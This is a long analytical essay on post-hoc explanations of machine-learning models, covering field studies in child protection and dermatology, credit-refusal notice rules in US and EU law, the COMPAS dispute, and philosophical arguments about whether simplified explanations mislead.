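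Training a new model without the column would make the explanation less misleading, because it would then leave out only information the model didn't use. But Zytek and colleagues warn that restricting a model to features people already find meaningful can reduce its accuracy and prevent it from finding unexpected patterns, some of which may be real.

The better remedy is to keep the bar and change the label, for example to "parents' dates of birth not on file: lowers the score, but is not evidence of safety". Someone should also find out why dates go missing, probably the social scientists who review the model rather than the screeners. In the Sibyl study, screeners had little time and disregarded the model when they thought it was wrong. Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that they used explanations to correct its logic.

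### What the reports can establish

A field report can show that a problem exists. One screener's remark is enough to prove that a readable feature can still confuse an expert, and the engineers' discussion shows how a filled-in value caused a false alarm. Laboratory studies with volunteers would probably have missed both problems.

Such reports give much less information about how common the problems are. The five settings are also not independent, since Kalyan Veeramachaneni of MIT co-wrote the papers on all five, and the teams were mostly evaluating tools they had built. *VBridge* relied on two case studies and interviews with four clinicians.

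The Sibyl test used real case descriptions but program-generated factor values, so the decisions could not be checked against real outcomes. The generated values may also have caused some of the distrust, because participants complained in two answers about confusing information, including discrepancies between the referral and the tool. The test had no comparison group without explanations, so "helpful in 91.8 per cent of reviews" measures satisfaction.

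Harm is even harder to detect this way. Users complain about explanations that look wrong, such as the missing date of birth, but have no reason to complain about one that looks right but includes a factor the model does not use. Revising a display until the complaints stop therefore runs the risk that Lipton warned of.

### Studies that checked decisions

Later research in child protection has mainly measured how the score affects outcomes, rather than how explanations do. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. When workers could see a risk score from 1 to 20, hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower than in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The workers knew what kinds of data the model used, but nobody told them why a particular score was high or low.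 The score therefore appears to have helped children without any explanation of individual scores.

According to the AEA RCT Registry, the trial was originally going to compare four groups: score alone, explanation alone, both, and neither. The explanations would have included factor contributions and a what-if display, much like Sibyl's. The partner organisation found this impractical, and only the comparison between a score and no score went ahead. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports another randomised evaluation of a score, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

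People who see a model's score without an explanation may come up with their own. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 referrals. Some of the teams saw a score without reasons. When it surprised them, they guessed at the cause, in one case "probably because of the alcohol". They also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model had no data on such records. In effect, the workers were explaining the model in features it did not use, and they had nothing to check their guesses against. They mostly used the guesses to justify decisions they had already made, and Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

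People also do not always perform best with the explanations they find most satisfying. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared three types of explanation for predictions about business processes. People were most satisfied with rules and found them easiest to understand. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the prediction, improved performance more but satisfied people less.

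The best evidence that experts make better decisions when explanations use their own terms comes from medicine. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on skin images that dermatologists had annotated with the characteristics they use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Seventy-six dermatologists then diagnosed 16 images each, first with only the AI's diagnosis and later also with an explanation that named such characteristics and showed where they were.

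The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent with the explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain is statistically significant, but some of it may come from seeing the pictures again, because the dermatologists had already seen the same ones without explanations. The test also used stored pictures rather than patients in a clinic.

Better diagnosis also does not prove that the explanations were faithful. An explanation that points to a real sign of melanoma can help a dermatologist even if that sign did not determine the classifier's output. Chanda and colleagues had in fact added a separate output layer for the diagnosis, trained partly on pictures without annotations, because the earlier version, trained only on annotated pictures, did not generalise well enough.

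## Credit refusals and risk scores: reasons given and factors used

An unfaithful explanation may still help a dermatologist, but a merely plausible reason is less useful to someone whose bank has refused her a loan. If the bank blames her income when its model relied on her profession, she may work to earn more, apply again and be refused again. American and European law both require an account of the factors actually used, and in both that account is meant to be readable. They differ on what to do when the real factors make little sense to the applicant.

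### The notice after a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B sets out the details. A lender's model may have hundreds of inputs, but a refusal notice usually lists a handful of reasons, so the lender needs a way to map the inputs to reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, and must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. In Zytek and colleagues' terms, that feature is readable and understandable but may not be meaningful.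 American law therefore puts accuracy ahead of meaningfulness.

The lender also does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

Choosing those few reasons is harder than it sounds. The commentary accepts two methods for scoring systems, and any other method with substantially similar results. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. With invented numbers, the two can give quite different notices:

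| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| Card balances | 20 | 25 | 5 | 38 | 18 |
| Years in current job | 12 | 14 | 2 | 23 | 11 |

A lender that gives two reasons would cite length of residence and age of automobile under the first method, and card balances and years in the job under the second. The two notices would share no reasons, even though the model and the applicant are the same and the model scored every factor cited.

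For a scorecard that only adds up points, the last column is the SHAP contribution with the sign reversed, if the comparison group is all applicants. A model whose inputs interact has no separate points for each factor, so a lender using one must first calculate contributions with a method such as SHAP. The choice of comparison group then matters in the same way.

### The two circulars and their withdrawal

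The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (May 2022) concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender that cannot do so may not use the algorithm. An endnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

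Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit, and a lender can tick the ones that apply. The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), released in September 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason when the true one is missing from the list. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of what it implies about future income. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop she used.

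These are two of the errors researchers have described in other settings. Projected income replaces the feature the model used with a more familiar one, and purchasing history is a category so broad that it hides the feature used. The Bureau objected that both would keep applicants from learning what had counted against them.

Neither circular is in effect, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave general reasons: it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. The Bureau did not argue that either circular had misread the law, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Its page for the second circular, *Adverse action notification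 requirements* (2023), now carries only a note that the content is archived.

The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars never imposed legal requirements, as the CFPB acknowledged in the second one, and much of their content repeated rules that exist elsewhere. The ban on ticking the closest listed reason comes from an appendix to Regulation B, and the duty to describe the factors actually scored comes from the commentary. The CFPB itself had added the warning about validating post-hoc explanations and the example of the profession, and the withdrawal removed both.

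The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. Its page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, summarises two final rules from April and May 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to the refusal notice. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons therefore appears unchanged as of late 2026. The May rule removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so outsiders will have less data to compare.

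The April rule may matter more for proxies. It removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). A notice that truthfully names the applicant's college can satisfy the requirement to give reasons. But Goyal and colleagues found that people who saw a university in an explanation did not recognise the model's bias against women. An applicant who did recognise it would now find it harder to object under Regulation B.

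That could change again, as the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the amendments on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). States are also making their own rules. From January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A complete list makes errors in the data easier to find, but it may not make the decision easier to understand, because it doesn't show which data mattered most.

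### A ten-euro phone contract in Austria

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, points out that CK's credit score was good, so it could not explain the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that her score was good, arguing that its logic, including which information it considered and how, was a trade secret.

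Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither provided this nor properly explained why it could not. Another court, in Vienna, then had to decide what the company must hand over. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, reports that this court thought CK should get at least the data processed, the mathematical formula behind the score and the specific values the company had assigned. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) for guidance.

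The questions concerned accuracy as well as how much to disclose. A company could give a clear account that did not match its real calculation, and the applicant would have no way of knowing. *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), an adviser's opinion that preceded the judgment, lists among the issues whether the information was accurate and consistent with the rating.

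In its judgment of 27 February 2025, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the CJEU considered the wording, context and purpose of the right. People need the information so that they can express their view and contest the decision. An explanation doesn't help them do this if they can't understand it or if it describes a procedure the company never followed. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a form that is "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", according to the ruling as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

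So neither a formula, however faithful, nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. That went against part of what the Vienna court had in mind. A simple explanation of a different procedure would also be inadequate, because the company did not apply that procedure.

According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is one way to meet both demands, and it resembles the interventions that separate a feature from its proxy. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK that a longer period at her address would have got her the contract, somebody with access to the system could check that claim by changing that one value.

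A company that claims a trade secret must still give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may learn less as a result, but the authority or court can compare the readable explanation with the actual calculation.

### The two rules side by side

Neither the American nor the European legal system lets a lender replace the factors it used with ones that people find more natural. If a model uses the age of the applicant's car, both require the lender to disclose that. But an American lender can write just "age of automobile", without saying whether the car was too old or too new. The European ruling also requires the company to explain how it used the data, so it would probably have to add something like "a car less than five years old would have changed the result".

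The American rule is easier to apply because a lender can check a list of four factors against its model, whereas under the European rule it must judge whether a description is intelligible. The American rule also covers refusals by human loan officers, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what to do next. The European rule requires more explanation, and each sentence added to make a procedure intelligible could describe it wrongly.

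Neither the commentary nor the CJEU's press release sets a minimum for how closely an approximation must match the model. A notice based on a surrogate that matches the model for 95 per cent of applicants would be accurate for most of them, but an applicant who is refused credit cannot tell from the notice whether she is among the other 5 per cent.

### COMPAS and the missing race variable

In credit and in the bail study, the worry was that an explanation would make a bad model look acceptable. The best-known dispute over a criminal risk score raises the opposite possibility, that an explanation can make a model seem to do something wrong when it does not.

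COMPAS is a commercial system that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, and its questionnaire does not ask about race. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years.

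| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Reoffended, but had a lower-risk score | 47.7% | 28.0% |

ProPublica also fitted a regression to predict whether a defendant got a higher-risk COMPAS score, and found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get one after allowing for criminal history, later offences, age and sex. The regression imitates COMPAS's outputs using race as a variable, so it explains the scores in features that COMPAS may not use.

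Northpointe answered the first result. Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), in *COMPAS Risk Scales*, argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, and by that standard COMPAS did well. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 59 per cent of the white ones and 63 per cent of the black ones reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed how both sides' figures could be right:

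false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of those with higher-risk scores who reoffend. In the Broward data, p was about 0.39 for white defendants and 0.51 for black defendants. Putting these into the formula gives false positive rates of about 23 and 44 per cent, close to what ProPublica found. When p differs between groups, an imperfect score cannot make all of the other three quantities equal across groups.

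Rudin objects to the second result, arguing that ProPublica should not have inferred from its regression that COMPAS itself depended on race beyond what follows from age and criminal history. A variable can improve an approximation of a model even if the model does not use it.

ProPublica's regression could attribute an effect of age to race because it sorted people into only three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Suppose a score depends only on exact age, and is 7 for a 26-year-old and 3 for a 44-year-old. Suppose also that three-quarters of the black defendants in the middle band are 26 and the rest are 44, with the proportions reversed for white defendants. The average scores are then 6 for black defendants and 4 for white defendants. The regression treats everyone in the band as the same age, so it attributes the 2-point gap to race.

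With equal numbers in each group, adding race raises the share of variation that the regression explains within this band from zero to 25 per cent. A method that selects features only to increase fidelity would therefore keep race in the explanation, even though changing a defendant's race would not change the score. Race improves the surrogate's fit only because the bands omit exact ages, much as Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations relied on other features once race was removed.

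In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) looked for this effect in real COMPAS scores. They found that the scores did not seem to depend linearly on age, although COMPAS's developer had indicated that they did. After they subtracted an estimated age curve, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

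The evidence shows only that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. The researchers had only some of the inputs and had to guess the shape of the curve, so COMPAS might still have depended on race in a way they could not detect. The dispute lasted because no outsider could change one answer and see how the score changed. Northpointe's secrecy hurt its critics and, if Rudin is right, the company itself.

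Her argument also doesn't affect ProPublica's first result. The error rates come from comparing scores with outcomes, so calculating them doesn't require knowing how COMPAS works. Someone can still think it unjust that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score, whether the cause was race, age or a history of arrests.

### Who chooses among the explanations

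Unlike ProPublica, which had no stake in protecting COMPAS, lenders and vendors have an interest in how their models look, and they usually choose the explanation method.

Lenders have many possible explanations to choose from. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom often found that explanation methods disagreed about the same prediction. The data scientists had no principled way to resolve these disagreements and tended to rely on personal preference, such as a favourite method. They were trying to understand their own models, whereas a company explaining a refusal to a customer also has to consider lawsuits, complaints and competitors who would like to know how it scores people.

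Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their main argument on this conflict of interest in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. The company picks the method, its settings and the comparison data, and since there is no agreed correct explanation, the customer cannot prove that the choice was wrong. They conclude that such explanations cannot deliver the transparency that the law is meant to ensure. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, distinguish tampering with the model or its data from merely selecting a convenient explanation. Selecting an explanation takes less effort and leaves the model unchanged, so an auditor who inspected only the model would find nothing odd.

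In the scorecard example, a lender that prefers not to reveal how heavily it weighs card balances could easily obscure this by comparing applicants with those who just passed. Card balances would then drop from first place to third, and the official commentary accepts this method. The lender also has a choice when advising applicants what to change, because several changes might reverse a refusal and it decides which to mention. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) adds that even a well-meaning lender has to guess which change would be easiest, since it knows little about the applicant's life.

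These works show that lenders have the opportunity and the motive to do this, but none documents a lender doing it. Lenders also have motives not to. In its first circular, the CFPB recalled that Congress expected the duty to give reasons to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain their decisions. State attorneys general can also still enforce federal consumer law. But the duty deters lenders only if somebody checks the reasons against the model, and the CFPB announced in 2025 that it would limit its own enforcement to what statute requires.

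A regulator could remove some of the lenders' discretion, without deciding which explanation is best, by requiring each lender to fix its method and comparison group before seeing any applications, and to file them. A lender could still make a self-serving choice, but it would have to use the same one for every applicant.

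## The philosophical argument: useful simplification or deception

A law can require lenders to give accurate reasons, but Rudin argues that "explanations must be wrong", because no explanation fitted to a black box can be accurate throughout. If one were, it would compute exactly what the model computes, and nobody would need the model.

### Whether every post-hoc explanation is wrong

Rudin's argument works for an explanation that, like the model, turns any input into an output. Vidal and Ferry's method for shrinking a collection of decision trees shows why. The small version agrees with the large one on every possible input, so nobody needs to keep the large one. When no small version exists, a readable surrogate has to disagree with its model on some inputs.

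Many explanations cover only part of a model's behavior. For example, "The model would have approved this applicant if she had earned €2,000 more" concerns only two inputs, her actual application and the same application with the higher income. Anyone with access to the model can check the statement by running the model on both. Because leaving things out does not make a statement false, it can be exactly true even though it can't be used to decide other applications. The argument therefore shows that a simple surrogate can't match a complicated model everywhere, but not that every explanation contains a falsehood.

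Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If readers can't tell which explanations are wrong, she argues, they can't trust any of them, or the model. This seems too strict, because a developer can run the surrogate and the model on the same case and discard the explanation if the outputs differ. It is much harder to catch a surrogate that gives the right output for the wrong reason, such as one that uses race in place of age and criminal history. Rudin considers this the more important problem, and it would remain even if some explanations were perfectly accurate.

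She also objects that a correct explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier. In one of her examples, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. They show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this weakness.

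Her advice to use readable models for high-stakes decisions is also supported by evidence independent of the philosophical argument. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. She also reports that three short rules, based mainly on age and past offences, predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. If a readable model does equally well, there is little reason to risk a misleading explanation, so the philosophical dispute matters most when no such model is available.

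### What readers can infer from a correct explanation

A reader may learn nothing about other cases from a correct statement about one case. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this worry. It starts with all the models that the reader considers possible. The prediction rules out the models that would have given a different output, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is *informative* if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other cases.

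Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns €30,000 and correctly tells her that the model would have approved her at €35,000. If she knows nothing else about the model, she can't infer that it would approve her at €36,000. Suppose the bank also tells her three facts: a score above 0 means approval, her score at €35,000 would be 0.2, and the score changes by at most 0.1 for each €1,000 of income. She can then work out that the model would approve her at any income between €33,000 and €37,000.

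Günther and colleagues prove that four common kinds of explanation are uninformative if the model can be arbitrarily complex. These are SHAP values, typical counterfactuals, gradients (which measure how fast the output changes with each feature) and anchors (rules such as "income above €40,000" that nearly always go with the same output). Collecting any finite number of these explanations does not help, even if whoever provides them is honest. They become informative if the reader knows that the model is simple enough, for example that it is a shallow decision tree.

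The results partly support Rudin, since they mean that explanations are most reliable for models that are already fairly simple. But the standard for having learned something is demanding, because readers must be able to rule out possibilities with certainty, and people usually make do with what is probable. The proofs also cover only tables of data. Günther and colleagues still expect explanations to be helpful for exploring data and finding bugs.

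### Fleisher's defence

Some critics go further than Rudin and call post-hoc explanations mere rationalizations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) report in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that one group of critics described these explanations as "fool's gold" that provides only "ersatz" understanding.

The philosopher Will Fleisher replied to this charge in 2022. He accepts that a surrogate works differently from the model and that the two sometimes give different outputs, but points out that successful scientific models have both faults and still help people understand the world. They contain *idealizations*, deliberate distortions that make the target easier to understand. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and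 temperature.

Fleisher regards a LIME surrogate as an idealized model of another model. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, summarises the three similarities to idealized models that Fleisher relies on. The surrogate is simpler than its target, as a linear model is simpler than a neural network. It marks which features made a difference by giving unimportant regions of a picture a weight of zero, much as the gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero. It also captures only one pattern among many, since it covers small changes to a single input and leaves out how the network behaves elsewhere.

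Fleisher responds to the suspicion that a surrogate is just a good story by arguing that scientists face the same doubt about any system they can understand only through models, such as the climate. Scientists judge those models by how well the models predict and explain, and he thinks surrogates should meet the same standard. He concedes that explanation methods often disagree with one another and that successful uses may be rare at present, and claims only that nothing rules out success in principle.

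LIME's explanations seem better grounded than an invented excuse, because LIME fits its surrogate to the results of thousands of experiments on the model. The comparison with the ideal gas law is weaker when it comes to readers. A physicist knows that molecules interact, so she takes the law's assumption of zero interaction to mean "negligible under these conditions". A patient looking at a scan has no such knowledge and may think that a greyed-out region had no effect at all. Sullivan likewise attributes the law's success mainly to an audience that knows where the distortions are.

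Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on the grounds that they are useful. Doctors rely on colleagues whose explanations often don't match the mental process behind their judgements. An explanation can still help a doctor predict how a system's output would change, or decide when to overrule it. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when it highlighted areas of the X-ray. They also ask why machines should be held to a higher standard than people. One possible answer is that a machine is easier to hold to that standard, because a hospital can rerun the model with one input changed and can't do the same with a colleague.

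Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not show how the world works. A reliable model's predictions match what happens, but neither reliability nor faithfulness shows that the model reaches its predictions through the same process that produces the events.

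Weld and Bansal describe a readable and highly accurate model of deaths from pneumonia that treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk. That was a true account of the model, but doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Researchers who checked the data concluded that patients with asthma had typically received prompt and aggressive treatment. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided that scientists test them against other evidence. Unlike the ideal gas law, which helps people understand gases, a surrogate on its own helps them understand only a classifier.

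### Sullivan's test for a successful idealization

Distortions can also do harm. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This reduced the amount of computation but put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Sullivan uses this case to show that it isn't enough to call something an idealization. In her view, Fleisher showed that methods such as LIME aim at a respectable kind of idealization, but not that they achieve it. Her framework has five parts:

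- *Purpose* is what the explanation is for, such as understanding a decision or finding out how to reverse it.
- *Idealization practice* is the kind of distortion used and the justification for it. Sullivan assumes that explanation methods practise "minimalist" idealization, which keeps the features that make a difference and distorts only the rest.
- *Ideals* are the values behind the practice. For minimalist idealization, they are simplicity and isolating what makes a difference.
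- *Rules* turn those ideals into tests that an explanation can pass or fail.
- *Presentation to users* covers whether people understand what the explanation is for and where its limits lie.

An idealization fails if it falls short on any of these or if they don't fit together. Sullivan offers three possible rules, in which b is the black-box model and e is the explanation:

- *Map* requires the same outputs everywhere: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
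- *Elimination* requires that removing features the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the model's decision unchanged: b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is all the features and Y is any group of the supposedly irrelevant ones.
- *Prob* relaxes either of these, so that the rule only has to hold with a probability above some threshold t.

The rules differ on the two-feature example from Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, where the model uses only x₂ and a misleading explanation uses only its proxy, x₁. Suppose the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.95, and "removing" a feature means replacing its value with the value from another randomly chosen case.

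| Test | Explanation that uses the proxy, x₁ | Explanation that uses the true feature, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Map, on ordinary data | Outputs agree in 90% of cases | Outputs agree in every case |
| Prob applied to map, with a threshold of 80% | Passes | Passes |
| Elimination | Removing x₂ changes half of the model's outputs | Removing x₁ changes nothing |

Elimination would reveal the proxy even if the two features were always equal, because it tests the claim that x₂ doesn't matter. Map would not reveal it unless the test included combinations of feature values that never occur in the data.

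As with SHAP, the test can miss the proxy if it replaces x₂ only with values that are likely given x₁. Anchors have the same weakness. An anchor's precision is the share of cases fitting the rule that receive the same label, which is close to a probabilistic version of elimination. But when the two features are always equal, the anchor "x₁ is at least 0" has a precision of 100 per cent for a model that ignores x₁. The test works only if the supposedly irrelevant features vary independently of the others.

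An explanation that lists every feature as relevant can also pass the elimination test, because there is nothing left to remove. The test is useful only if the explanation must also be as short as possible, as the minimalist ideal requires. Sullivan points out that developers would have to run the test separately for each decision. She thinks a high probability of passing may be enough for finding bugs, but users may want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one.

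She concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations suffer from "widespread idealization failure". For map, she cites tests in which the best method agreed with the model only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experimental test for elimination, so she relies on studies in which researchers tricked LIME and SHAP into hiding the most important feature. Her conclusion about elimination is therefore a reasonable suspicion rather than a measured failure rate. Map is also a harsh test of LIME, which is designed to match the model only near one input.

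In her discussion of trust, she mistakenly says Lakkaraju and Bastani found that LIME could manipulate users' trust. Their bail study used a modified version of MUSE, a method that produces if-then rules. The study still shows that explanations can mislead people, but it is not evidence against LIME in particular.

Counterfactual explanations often fail because they are used both to explain a decision and to advise people on how to change it. An explanation of why the model refused a loan has to be true of the model. Advice on how to get the loan also has to be true of the world, where changing one thing often changes others. If the applicant's gender made the biggest difference, an honest explanation must include it, even though it is useless as advice. Sullivan accepts advice that omits the main reason, as long as the lender makes clear that the advice does not explain the decision.

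Sullivan suggests using several explanation methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. In one study, attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks on SHAP also affected LIME. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting answers, and too many explanations can confuse people. Sullivan therefore thinks this approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

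### Separating accuracy from persuasion

Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and proposes a way to separate them. The developer first fits the most accurate surrogate that the chosen type of model allows, then simplifies it for readers. For example, the developer might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep, then cut off everything below the tenth level.

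The advantage is that anyone can see how much simplifying the tree reduced its fidelity to the model. Suppose the full tree agrees with the model on 97 per cent of cases and the shortened one on 91 per cent. Simplifying the tree for readers has then reduced its fidelity by six percentage points. A developer who fitted only the short tree would know that it disagreed with the model on 9 per cent of cases, but not how much of that disagreement came from making the tree readable.

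However, the translation into readable features happens in the first step, so a developer who leaves race out of those features has distorted the explanation before measuring anything. If another feature is a good proxy for race, fidelity will still be high. The comparison would be more revealing if the first surrogate could use every feature the model has, including any the developer would rather not show.

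Herman's other proposal is to include the user's expectations openly in the calculation, by adding this term to the error that the fitting process minimises:

C · Σ (y_user(xᵢ) − y_expl(xᵢ))²

Here y_user is the output the user expects for case i, y_expl is the output of the explanation, and C measures how strongly the user trusts their own judgement, from 0 to 1. The higher C is, the more the explanation matches what the user already believes. This can flatter users, much as methods that developers tune to please them do without a formula. Because C is explicit, a reviewer could set it to zero and see how the explanation changes.

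### Letting readers ask questions

Weld and Bansal ask how anyone can be sure that a post-hoc explanation is not "sweeping important details under the rug". They propose letting users question the explanation. A user could ask why the model didn't choose a different label, request more detail about one group (such as women over 50), or see the training examples that most influenced the decision. Users could also add a feature to the explanation, remove one, or change the input and run the model again.

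In their example, a classifier correctly labels a picture as a fish, but LIME's explanation makes the user suspect that the classifier is relying on the background. The user asks for the most influential training pictures, but these contain both sea anemones and clownfish, so they don't settle the question. The user then edits out the background and resubmits the picture. This intervention can distinguish the effect of the fish from that of the background, which rereading the first explanation could not do.

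Changing the vocabulary would help with broad categories. Someone who saw "socioeconomic factors: +0.02" could ask for race separately and discover that the other factors had cancelled out its large contribution. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) continue this line of work in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*. They treat explaining as an activity with a goal and a setting, and are developing a framework for interactive explanations from that view.

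This remedy has two problems. First, people have to know what to ask, and an applicant who has never thought of her college as a proxy for gender won't test it. Second, Weld and Bansal want users to continue until they are satisfied with their understanding, but people often feel they understand a model when they don't, so many would probably stop too early. A few compulsory questions, such as what happens when the race column changes, would depend less on the user's curiosity.

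### Whether deception requires intent

Sullivan contrasts successful idealizations with explanations that are "deceptive" regardless of the developer's intent. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) also uses the word broadly. Its taxonomy includes unintentional deception, which results from the limits of a method or from human factors, and intentional deception by fabrication, concealment or manipulation. On the stricter definition, which requires intent, the unintentional cases are misleading but not deceptive.

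It may not matter to the person who receives an explanation whether it is a deception or an honest simplification. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who rejects a proposal because it threatens his own role but gives lack of money as the reason. Lack of money could be a good reason to reject it, but an employee who found the money would be refused again, because money did not decide the matter. A loan applicant who acts on a proxy feature is in the same position, even if the lender believed the explanation.

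Intent matters for assigning blame and for preventing misleading explanations. A developer who didn't know that the colours LIME uses to replace parts of an image can leave an object recognisable needs better information, while one who deliberately hid race inside a broad category needs regulatory oversight. Calling both deceptive obscures this difference and may make honest developers less willing to admit mistakes.

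But the stricter definition can also be too lenient. Tekkesinoglu describes a grey area in which people deliberately ignore or exploit a method's known limits. Suppose a company tries three explanation methods, notices that one makes its model look fairer, and chooses it without asking why. The company has fabricated nothing, and it could say that the method is standard. Tekkesinoglu warns that practitioners, auditors and regulators find it difficult to tell such opportunism from a good-faith choice.

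It is more practical to ask what the company knew, or could easily have found out, than what it intended. A developer with access to the model can often change a supposedly irrelevant feature and rerun the model with little effort. If the output changes and the company uses the explanation anyway, it can no longer claim that it misled people by accident. Choosing not to run the test is harder to judge, but when the model is used to decide someone's bail or medical treatment, that choice looks more like negligence than bad luck.
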